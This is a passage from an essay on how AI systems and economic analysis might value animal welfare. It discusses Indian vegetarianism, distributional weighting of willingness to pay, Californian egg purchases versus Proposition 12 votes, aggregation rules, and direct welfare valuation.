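But if social pressure disqualified a diet, few purchases anywhere would count, because meat eaters also follow the customs they grew up with. A child in Texas doesn't choose beef any more than a child in Gujarat chooses lentils. The pressure does differ in degree. People are free to change an ordinary habit, but not when they face eviction or violence for doing so, so a developer has more reason to discount purchases made under such threats.

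Not all lower-caste vegetarians are imitating higher castes, either. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas argued that lower castes often adopt higher-caste customs, including vegetarianism, to raise their standing. The anthropologist Amit Desai disputes that this explains vegetarianism among poor villagers in central India. Their own reasons included protection against witchcraft, which again concerns the eater rather than the animal. The most convincing evidence would come from people who gave up meat where nobody expected them to, such as the 8% of Muslims who told Pew that they were vegetarian, although some of them may have been too poor to buy meat.

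### Vegetarians who eat meat

About 39% of Indians call themselves vegetarian, but only about 20% say they have never eaten meat, fish or eggs. Critics can reasonably ask why a system should trust what people profess when they don't live by it.

The answer depends on why the two figures differ, which the surveys don't show. Someone who believes that killing animals is wrong but eats meat at weddings has a sincere conviction and a weak will, so their statement is good evidence of what they value. Someone who tells an interviewer they are vegetarian to avoid trouble has no such conviction, and their statement is worthless as evidence. A third person may use the word for anyone who rarely eats meat, so their statement has to be interpreted in that sense.

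Those who would rely on purchases instead face the same difficulty. Shoppers in Europe and the United States also say they care about farm animals and then buy the cheapest eggs. A developer who accepts that these shoppers may care more than their purchases suggest should accept the same of a Hindu who sometimes eats fish. A fair rule would treat both groups' statements as evidence of concern and reduce their weight by similar amounts, unless there are signs that one group is under more pressure to give a particular answer, as there are in India.

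### Whether one group's tradition should bind others

India's government served only vegetarian food to foreign leaders at a BRICS summit dinner in New Delhi in September 2026. The opposition politician Rahul Gandhi objected that 80% of Indians eat meat (Deccan Chronicle, *80% Of Indians Are Non-Vegetarian*, 2026). The Tribune criticised the menu for presenting a minority's diet as the national one and stigmatising everyone else. One vegetarian dinner did the guests little harm, but a system that took "the Indian view" of animals from such a menu would make the same mistake of treating a minority's diet as the nation's.

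Political philosophers have debated similar conflicts, mostly in Western countries, in which a majority objects to how a minority treats animals. Paula Casal's "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?" (2003) examines legal exemptions that let religious groups kill animals in ways the law otherwise forbids, such as slaughter without stunning. Casal doubts that these exemptions are justified. A practice may matter a great deal to a community, but it harms the animals, and they get nothing from the culture.

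In "Animal Rights, Multiculturalism, and the Left" (2014), Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson accept that majorities use the defense of animals as an excuse to attack minorities. Majorities often condemn a minority's customs while excusing the treatment of the much larger number of animals on their own farms. Kymlicka and Donaldson want the same standard applied to everyone, including the majority, which leaves minorities' treatment of animals open to criticism too.

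Claire Jean Kim's *Dangerous Crossings* (2015) examines American disputes over live-animal markets in San Francisco's Chinatown, whaling by the Makah people and dogfighting. In each, one side objected to cruelty and the other to racism, and each tended to dismiss the other's complaint. Kim asks both sides to acknowledge that animals and minorities can suffer injustice at the same time. That makes the disputes fairer but doesn't settle them, since someone must still decide, for example, whether the Makah may hunt whales.

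In India, the positions are partly reversed. Vegetarians are a minority, but they are concentrated in the highest-status castes, while many of the people burdened by beef laws are Muslims and Dalits. Deciding by numbers or protecting disadvantaged groups would favour the meat eaters, and deferring to tradition would favour the vegetarians, but all three rules leave out what happens to the cow.

The single standard that Kymlicka and Donaldson defend does better. A law that forbids killing cows but lets exporters slaughter buffaloes by the million is hard to justify by the animals' interests, since a buffalo can suffer as a cow can. The same is true of a Western law that bans a minority's method of slaughter but still lets the majority keep animals in cages. Hialeah, Florida, could not plausibly say that it was simply protecting animals when it forbade animal sacrifice but allowed people to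 kill animals for most other purposes, and the US Supreme Court struck down its rules in 1993.

A law should also rest on reasons that people outside the tradition could accept, such as the injury to the animal, rather than on purity or rebirth. In 2016, the Bombay High Court overturned Maharashtra's ban on possessing beef from outside the state, ruling that telling citizens what not to eat infringes their right to be let alone. That argument is strong against a rule about purity but weaker against one that protects animals from harm, because the buyer's choice also affects the animal.

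School meals are a harder case. AsiaNews' *The myth of vegetarian India* reports that West Bengal's new government wants to put ISKCON, the Hare Krishna movement, in charge of school meals, and that ISKCON plans to remove eggs. The Tribune puts the share of vegetarians in the state at 1%, and about one child in three there is malnourished. Removing eggs would spare some hens a life in a cage, which is a real benefit regardless of how many people in the state are vegetarian. An AI system advising the state would have to weigh that benefit against the children's need for protein and check whether the replacement meals could supply enough.

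## Whose valuations should count, and with what weight

An AI system advising West Bengal on school eggs would need some estimate of how much a hen's welfare matters. If it took that estimate from purchases, people with more money would have had more influence on it. The obvious objection is that having money gives nobody special authority over how much animals matter, so a valuation learned from purchases seems to have no authority to settle how anyone should treat a hen.

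The first premise is true of a system that adds up dollars. It is partly true of other systems, because wealth also affects who appears in the data and how often. Developers can correct for some of this, so the premise describes what happens if nobody intervenes.

Earning money gives people a claim on goods, such as better eggs for themselves. It doesn't follow that their opinion of hens should count for as much as twenty other people's, so a defender of market weights can't refute the second premise just by saying that people earned their money, even if that were true of every dollar. The rich also don't seem to know more about the subject, since a badly paid poultry worker has seen far more of how hens live than most people who buy pastured eggs.

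A better defence is that paying shows sincerity, since anyone can say they care about hens, but a person who gives up money has shown it. However, a dollar is a bigger sacrifice for someone on $4,000 a year than for someone on $80,000. A test of sincerity should therefore look at how much the buyer sacrifices, which is an argument for correcting for wealth.

Both premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion depends on what the valuation is for. Wealth weighting is right for a supermarket deciding how many cage-free eggs to stock, because the supermarket needs to know how much customers will spend. The objection applies when someone uses the same figure to decide what a hen's welfare is worth. Removing the effect of wealth wouldn't be enough to make the figure authoritative on that question, because people could all be wrong about hens even if their valuations counted equally.

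### Davidson's defence of unequal money values

Davidson defends money values that depend on income, at least for people. Suppose that preventing one more death costs €10 million in a rich country and €1 million in a poor one, where people can't yet afford many cheap precautions. A company with factories in both has €8 million to spend on safety, which could prevent one death in the rich country's factory or five in the poor country's.

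Most people would choose to prevent the five deaths. Davidson argues that, by the logic of welfare economics, the company should prevent the one. The workers in the poor country could save five lives for only €5 million by spending it outside the factory, on clean water or health care. The workers in the rich country could therefore pay them €5 million in return for the safer factory, and both groups would be better off than if the company had spent the money in the poor country. On this view, the injustice lies in the inequality of wealth and in the usual failure to make the €5 million payment, not in the lower money value put on a poor worker's safety in itself.

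Cost–benefit analysis usually tests whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It does not require them to do so, which is a serious problem. If a billionaire gains €1,000 and a poor person loses €900, the policy passes. Davidson accepts that without compensation such a policy very probably makes people worse off overall. Defenders of the test can reply that policies that pass it make a society richer, and that governments then use some of the wealth to help the people who lost.

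Davidson doubts that this reply works for animals. Governments don't give animals' welfare equal consideration, so we have little reason to expect that hens will eventually share in the gains from cheaper eggs. Money can't compensate a hen, so people would have to compensate her in kind, by improving her life as much as the policy made it worse. If a project did that, Davidson points out, nobody would need to put a price on her loss.

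The factory example also depends on the workers valuing their own safety. A poor worker who would rather have €1 million than a safer machine has a better use for the money. A poor shopper who won't pay $0.50 more for cage-free eggs also has a better use for the money, though the hen does not. This makes the shopper's choice reasonable, but it is no reason to treat the amount as a measure of how much the cage harms the hen.

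### Correcting the dollars

The most direct correction is to multiply each person's money values by a distributional weight. The standard formula is

weight = (median income / person's income)^*ε*

where *ε* is the elasticity of marginal utility. In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget put this formula into Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations, and set *ε* at 1.4. If the median income is $75,000, a dollar gained or lost counts as $4.70 for a household on $25,000, as $0.25 for one on $200,000 and as less than three cents for one on $1 million. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights. The Trump administration rescinded the new version in 2025.

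The egg buyer with an income of $80,000 would pay $1.00 more for a cage-free carton, and the buyer with an income of $4,000 would pay $0.05 more. These weights count the dollar as $0.91 and the five cents as $3.03.

Weights this large worry even people who support the method. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, recommends keeping weights between 0.2 for the rich and 5 for the poor. Otherwise, effects on the poorest people could outweigh effects on everyone else, which critics call a "tyranny of the poor". The paper acknowledges that the limits are arbitrary. About 85% of American households fall between them, but the limits can still noticeably change the result when a policy's costs or benefits fall mainly on the very rich or the very poor. Worldwide, most people are poor enough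 to reach the upper limit. Under that limit, the poorer egg buyer's five cents would count as only $0.25, so a developer who applied American limits to worldwide purchases would undo most of the correction.

Purchase records can also supply the weights for a whole group. Equitable Growth describes an analysis of a proposed federal rule on testing cosmetics that contain talc. The analysts used records from households that logged their shopping to see who bought the products, and assumed that each household's costs would rise in proportion to how much it bought. The heaviest buyers were relatively poor, so each dollar of cost to consumers counted as $1.96. The benefits went to slightly richer buyers, so each dollar of benefit counted as $1.40. With these weights, a rule that brought consumers $10 million in benefits for $9 million in costs would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but fail a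 weighted one, because the benefits would count as about $14 million and the costs as about $17.6 million.

A ban on cages for hens raises prices for people who buy the cheapest eggs. If those people are poorer than average, distributional weights increase the ban's estimated cost. The same weights also increase the value that poor people place on hens, so weighting could strengthen or weaken the case for a ban. Weighting may often change the result little. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, Equitable Growth found that it raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29.

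Opponents of the 2023 weights argue that they redistribute money wastefully. With a weight of 4.7, an agency could justify spending $4 to spare a family on $25,000 a loss of $1. If it gave the family $2 in cash instead, the family and the taxpayer would both be better off. Opponents also object that the choice of 1.4, and adding up people's wellbeing this way, expressed one administration's moral views and not society's. Fifteen former presidents and editors of the field's professional society and journal signed a letter against the weights, saying among other things that most agencies lacked the tools and experience to use them. Equitable Growth replies that analysts at the Food and Drug Administration have already used them with ordinary statistical software.

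The point about cash is strong when an agency is deciding whose houses to protect from floods. It is much weaker here, because sending money to a poor shopper does nothing for a caged hen, and the weights are used only to estimate how much the shopper cares about the hen. The complaint about moral views is fair, but leaving the dollars unweighted is also a moral choice. The strongest practical reason for caution is that the result depends heavily on *ε*, which economists can't estimate precisely.

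### What Californians bought and how they voted

A ballot gives each voter the same weight, so no one has to estimate what a dollar is worth. In 2018, Californians voted on Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for all hens whose eggs were sold in the state. It passed with 63% of the vote, although only about a quarter of the state's eggs came from cage-free hens at the time. Buyers of cage-free and other premium eggs made up about 30% of the market. Even if all of them voted yes, roughly 47% of everyone else must have voted to raise the price of the eggs they bought.

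Woolley used the two sets of choices to separate use value from non-use value, first fitting a choice model to 2018 supermarket sales. The median result was that shoppers would pay only $0.11 more per dozen for cage-free eggs, while the actual premium was at least $1. At about 24 dozen eggs per person a year, the $0.11 comes to about $2.60.

In the second step, Woolley estimated how much worse off the law would make a typical buyer of ordinary eggs each year in each of 19,061 voting precincts, and compared this cost with the vote. A simple comparison showed no effect of cost. Woolley suspected that in places where people liked premium food, cage-free eggs were more expensive and voters had more sympathy for hens, which would hide the effect. Woolley therefore used only the differences in cost that came from what supermarket chains stocked in their other shops. With that change, each extra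 dollar of cost a year reduced support among buyers of ordinary eggs by a little under two percentage points in an evenly divided precinct.

If we know how strongly cost affects votes, we can calculate the cost at which a typical voter would be undecided, which is the most that voter would pay for the law. For the median voter, this was about $20 a year, of which $17 was non-use value, meaning what the person would pay for better treatment of the state's hens apart from any benefit from their own eggs. A Californian eats about as many eggs in a year as one hen lays, so the votes imply a value of very roughly $20 per hen per year, and the purchases $2.60. A system that learned from purchases would therefore value the same improvement in a hen's life at about an eighth as much as one that learned from votes.

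Woolley's study attributes the entire difference to collective choice and doesn't estimate how much is due to wealth. Its model lets willingness to pay differ between richer and poorer areas, but assumes that a change in a person's own income wouldn't alter what they would pay, because eggs cost the typical household so little. The study therefore doesn't show that the difference arises because equal votes let poor people express concern they can't afford to express when shopping.

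That share is probably small. The law raised the price of eggs for poor voters as much as for rich ones, so being poor can't easily explain why someone would refuse the premium in the shop and then vote to pay it. Collective choice explains it well, because a shopper's extra $25 a year improves the life of about one hen, whereas the same $25 paid under the law comes with everybody else's and improves the lives of millions. Wealth could still matter a little, because households that buy more eggs have more influence on sales figures. But precincts with higher incomes were less likely to vote yes, once Woolley allowed for politics, education and other differences between them.

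Some of the gap may arise because people voted yes partly to feel virtuous. A single vote almost never decides a statewide ballot, so they could do this with little chance of changing what they paid for eggs. Woolley accepts that if they did, the $17 is an upper limit on what they would pay for the hens' sake. But voters responded to local egg prices, which suggests that they weren't ignoring the cost.

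### Six people and one hen

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. In an invented group of six, one person is rich, three have middle incomes and two are poor. The table shows what each would pay for a chicken dinner and what each would pay to spare a hen.

| Person | For a chicken dinner | To spare a hen | Value of the hen, in dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rich person | $20 | $40 | 2 |
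| Three middling people, each | $5 | $2.50 | 0.5 |
| Two poor people, each | $1 | $10 | 10 |

The last column shows each person's own tradeoff with their wealth taken out. Multiplying it by the price of a dinner ($20, $5 or $1) turns it back into money. If the three income groups also belong to three different food cultures, four reasonable aggregation rules give four different answers.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Value of the hen, in dinners |
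|---|---|---|
| Each dollar counts equally | $67.50 for hens / $37 for dinners | 1.82 |
| Each person counts equally | 23.5 / 6 | 3.92 |
| Median person | Halfway between 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 |
| Each food culture counts equally | (2 + 0.5 + 10) / 3 | 4.17 |

Removing money from the calculation more than doubles the hen's value if we average across people, so that each person's strength of feeling counts, but lowers it by a third if we use the median. Equal votes can therefore be worse for animals than market weights. If the six people voted on giving up one dinner each for every hen spared, they would split three to three. Adding one more person with a middling valuation would defeat the proposal and lower the median to 0.5, while the average across people would fall only to 3.43.

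Counting cultures equally stops a large culture from outweighing a small one. But the rich person in this example is the only member of their culture, and so has three times the influence of each middling person. The result also depends on how people are divided into cultures. If the middling people were counted as two cultures instead of one, the figure would fall from 4.17 to 3.25, even though no one's valuations had changed.

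Averaging across people assumes that a chicken dinner is worth the same to all of them. If the two poor people get only a tenth as much from it as the others, their 10 dinners count as 1 on a common scale, and the average falls from 3.92 to 0.92. The money-weighted figure stays at 1.82 because it uses only dollar amounts. That is much of its appeal to economists, who have no agreed way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. But treating 1.82 as a measure of how much the hen matters to the group also requires such a comparison, because it assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

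If a hen's value is measured in chicken dinners, a vegetarian who would pay nothing for such a dinner values her at an infinite number of them, however mild their concern for her. A developer would have to measure that concern against something else the vegetarian enjoys, such as a good vegetable curry, and then decide how their enjoyment of it compares with other people's enjoyment of chicken.

### A separate valuation for each place

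A developer could avoid some of these choices by keeping separate valuations for places such as Texas, Gujarat and Denmark, and having the system use whichever applied. Davidson expects money values to differ by region anyway, because they depend on what each place already does to protect people and animals.

Using each place's own valuations would suit an assistant that plans menus or advises a local shop, and it would stop American spending from setting the value of a hen in Nigeria. It would not correct for differences in wealth within each place, and a state average can hide a minority's valuations just as a national average can. In India, where vegetarianism varies with caste, a single figure for one state would still favour one side of a local dispute.

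Trade also makes it unclear which country's valuation to use. When someone in China eats beef from Brazil, the system could use either country's. If it uses the buyer's, two cattle on the same farm can have different values because their meat is going to different countries. If it uses the one where the animal lived, a company could move its farms to wherever the valuation was lowest. Local valuations make sense as a description of what people in each place want, but they are hard to accept as an account of what a cow is owed, because she feels the same on either side of a border.

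### Reweighting the training data

Developers who do want one model can change how much each record counts when they train it. Every choice normally counts once, but a weighted choice model maximises

Σ *v* × log(probability of the recorded choice)

where *v* is the weight of each record. If a person made 50 purchases, setting *v* to 1/50 for each gives that person a total weight of 1. Multiplying again by a group's share of the population, divided by its share of the people in the data, makes the group count as much as its numbers warrant. The same method works when people compare a chatbot's answers, as long as the developer knows something about who they were.

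Giving some records more weight than others makes the estimates less precise. Suppose 900 records come from rich buyers and 100 from poor ones, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each poor buyer's record then needs nine times the weight of a rich buyer's. The 1,000 records are then about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). If the poor group had left only ten records, a few odd purchases could determine the model's estimate for the whole group. And if those ten came from the only people in a village with bank cards, the developer would be treating those people's habits as everyone's.

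Weights of this kind still produce an average. Another approach is to train a model to do as well as possible by whichever group it currently serves worst. For the six people above, that would mean choosing the value that minimizes the largest gap between it and any one person's valuation. That value is 5.25, halfway between the lowest valuation, 0.5, and the highest, 10, and it is higher than the result of any of the four rules in the table. The rich person has no effect on it, and neither does the number of people at each end. This approach protects small groups, including those with strange views, so two people who each valued a hen at 100 dinners would raise the result above 50.

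A third possibility is to train a separate model for each group and combine their estimates afterwards. Someone still has to choose the rule for combining them, but other people can see that rule and argue about it. The final number from a single pooled model doesn't show whether the groups agreed.

### Valuing the animal's welfare directly

All these methods start from what people want for animals, whereas direct valuation starts from how well the animals' lives go. In one proposal that Davidson describes, researchers first convert a change in an animal's life into human terms by estimating how much welfare its species is capable of compared with people. They then multiply the result by the money value that economists already put on a year of healthy human life.

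The hard part is converting years of animal life into years of human life. Carlier and Treich report an estimate by Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, based on the number of neurons in the brain, that one year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life or 10,700 years of fish life. If a healthy human year were worth, say, $500,000, a year of the best possible life for a pig would be worth about $1,450. A change that improved the pig's life by a quarter of the scale would be worth about $360 a year, regardless of whether shoppers cared about it.

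Brain size may be a poor guide to suffering. Carlier and Treich quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested that a less intelligent species might need more pain than a clever one to learn the same lesson. Davidson objects that economists' estimates of the value of a year of human life can't price a harm as large and certain as a life in a crowded shed, because they are derived from what people pay to avoid small risks, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job.

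The method's results also depend on wealth, because people in poor countries have less money and so pay less to avoid small risks. If the value of a human year were ten times higher in one country than in another, as in Davidson's factory example, a pig in the richer country would be worth ten times as much as an identical pig in the poorer one. A developer could avoid this by using one value worldwide, or by leaving money out and comparing human years with pig years. Davidson similarly argues that anyone who can compare welfare across species has little need for prices.

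Davidson proposes pricing a harm at the cost of undoing it, which doesn't require comparing an animal's experience with a person's. To value a bat killed by a wind turbine, analysts would list measures that save bats elsewhere, such as bat boxes or switching off turbines at certain times. They would rank these from least to most expensive and use the cost of the last one needed to make up the loss. One estimate based on the cost of restoring habitat is about $13,000 a bat. A similar calculation from the cost of protecting tigers gives more than $200,000 a tiger.

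These prices depend on how much people have already done, though. Where nobody has protected a species, cheap improvements remain, so the price of a harm to it is low. Davidson accepts this and says that the price would rise if people did more. A low price shows that the animals are cheap to help, but a system that used it as a measure of importance would rank neglected animals lowest.

Economists can also include animals' welfare directly in a policy's goal. Carlier and Treich describe a 1992 model by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson in which people eat grain or animals, and the animals eat grain too. Extra feed improves the animals' lives but not the meat, so people have no reason to pay for the feed and markets keep the animals at the bare minimum. A tax on meat reduces the number of animals but leaves each one just as badly off. The model counts a unit of welfare equally in every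 species. Carlier and Treich think few people would accept giving a rat or an insect the same moral weight as a person, and suggest that the weights could differ by species.

### What people say the weights should be

Most people, at least in France, reject the idea that animals matter only because humans care about them. In *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) asked 1,526 French adults how much weight public decisions should give to an animal's suffering, compared with an equal amount of human suffering. Only 3.4% said none, and another 3.6% said it should count only insofar as it upsets people. The other 93% wanted it to count directly. About 42% gave it the same weight as human suffering, and 22% gave it more. In an earlier Swedish survey that asked the same question, 49% chose equal weight and 3% chose more.

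Espinosa and Treich find the 22% implausibly high and suspect that some people were expressing strong feelings about animals or had misread the question. The question also asked about *equal amounts* of suffering, so the answers don't show how much people think a hen suffers in a cage, and nobody had to pay anything. Still, in the comparison between species, 88% said that equal suffering in a cow and a chicken should count equally, a view that neither meat prices nor sales would suggest.

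In their answers, people who earned more than €3,000 a month gave animals less weight than those who earned between €1,000 and €2,000, and the difference was statistically significant in 95% of the many versions of the analysis. Weighting these answers by wealth would therefore lower the value given to animals, whereas weighting what people pay for cage-free eggs by wealth usually raises the value given to hens. People who ate more animal products also gave animals less weight. Carlier and Treich mention that this may be because people who eat meat persuade themselves that farm animals live well, to feel less guilty. If so, what people buy still partly influences the principles they state.

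Anyone designing a system that valued animals directly would also have to decide how to treat human concern for them. If the two are added together, a dog's suffering counts once for the dog and again for everyone who is upset by it, while a carp's counts once. Economists usually advise against such double counting, but 83% of Espinosa and Treich's respondents favoured it. Their position is understandable, since an owner's distress is real, but it would give still more protection to the animals people already love and less to the others.

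### Animals without a vote

Even if a developer's data included everyone on Earth, with equal influence and an honest report of how strongly each person felt, a hen's interests would still affect the result only through people who cared about her.

Carlier and Treich illustrate this with a story about aliens who conquer Earth and farm humans for meat. The aliens care about us a little, and some pay extra for free-range human meat. Their society is wealthy and egalitarian, so an economist who studied their shopping would have little income inequality to correct for. Even so, hardly any human would accept the premium on free-range meat as the measure of how much we matter, and giving each alien an equal vote wouldn't change that.

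Humans will write the laws and train the systems, so an animal's interests can only count if humans decide that they do. But that doesn't mean humans should base the decision on what people are willing to pay. A good judge in a custody case decides what happens to a child by considering what would be best for the child, not by adding up how much the adults in the room would pay.

Davidson uses small children to make a similar point. A one-year-old has no money and can't make considered choices, and what her parents would pay for her safety mostly shows what she is worth to them. Davidson proposes that an analyst instead ask what improvement elsewhere in the child's life would make up for a given risk. An analyst can ask the same question on behalf of an animal. The question is then at least about the hen's own life, though the analyst might get the answer wrong and is less likely to understand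 a hen than a child.

Others reply that a tally of people's valuations has a legitimacy that an expert's estimate lacks. If a system overruled what most people wanted because a formula based on neurons favoured chickens, those people could fairly ask who had chosen the formula. This is a good reason for elected governments, not AI developers, to settle how far animals' interests should limit what people may do, but it doesn't justify including the public's wishes in the estimate of the animals' welfare. A government can take advice on how much a cage harms a hen and still decide to allow cages, just as it can hear how many people a road will kill and still build it. Its advisers would have to report what people want and how the animals fare separately, because combining them into one number would hide the conflict that the government needs to resolve.

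People who believe that animals have rights would reject both figures. Davidson notes that in their view, raising animals for food is wrong however much humans gain from it, just as forcing people to take part in a lethal game show is wrong however large the audience. A system could represent this position, like that of people who refuse to name a price, only as a limit on what it may recommend. But it would then be imposing on everyone a view that few people live by.

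Animals' own choices can also provide some evidence. Carlier and Treich recommend more research on these choices, which can reveal preferences much as people's choices do. If a hen will give up food to get more space, the space evidently matters to her. Davidson objects that such tradeoffs have no meaning in human money, because hens and people don't trade with one another. The tradeoffs could still improve the treatment scores that a choice model uses, which now come from human experts or carton labels. But they can't show how much of a hen's space is worth giving up for an egg in a malnourished child's lunch.
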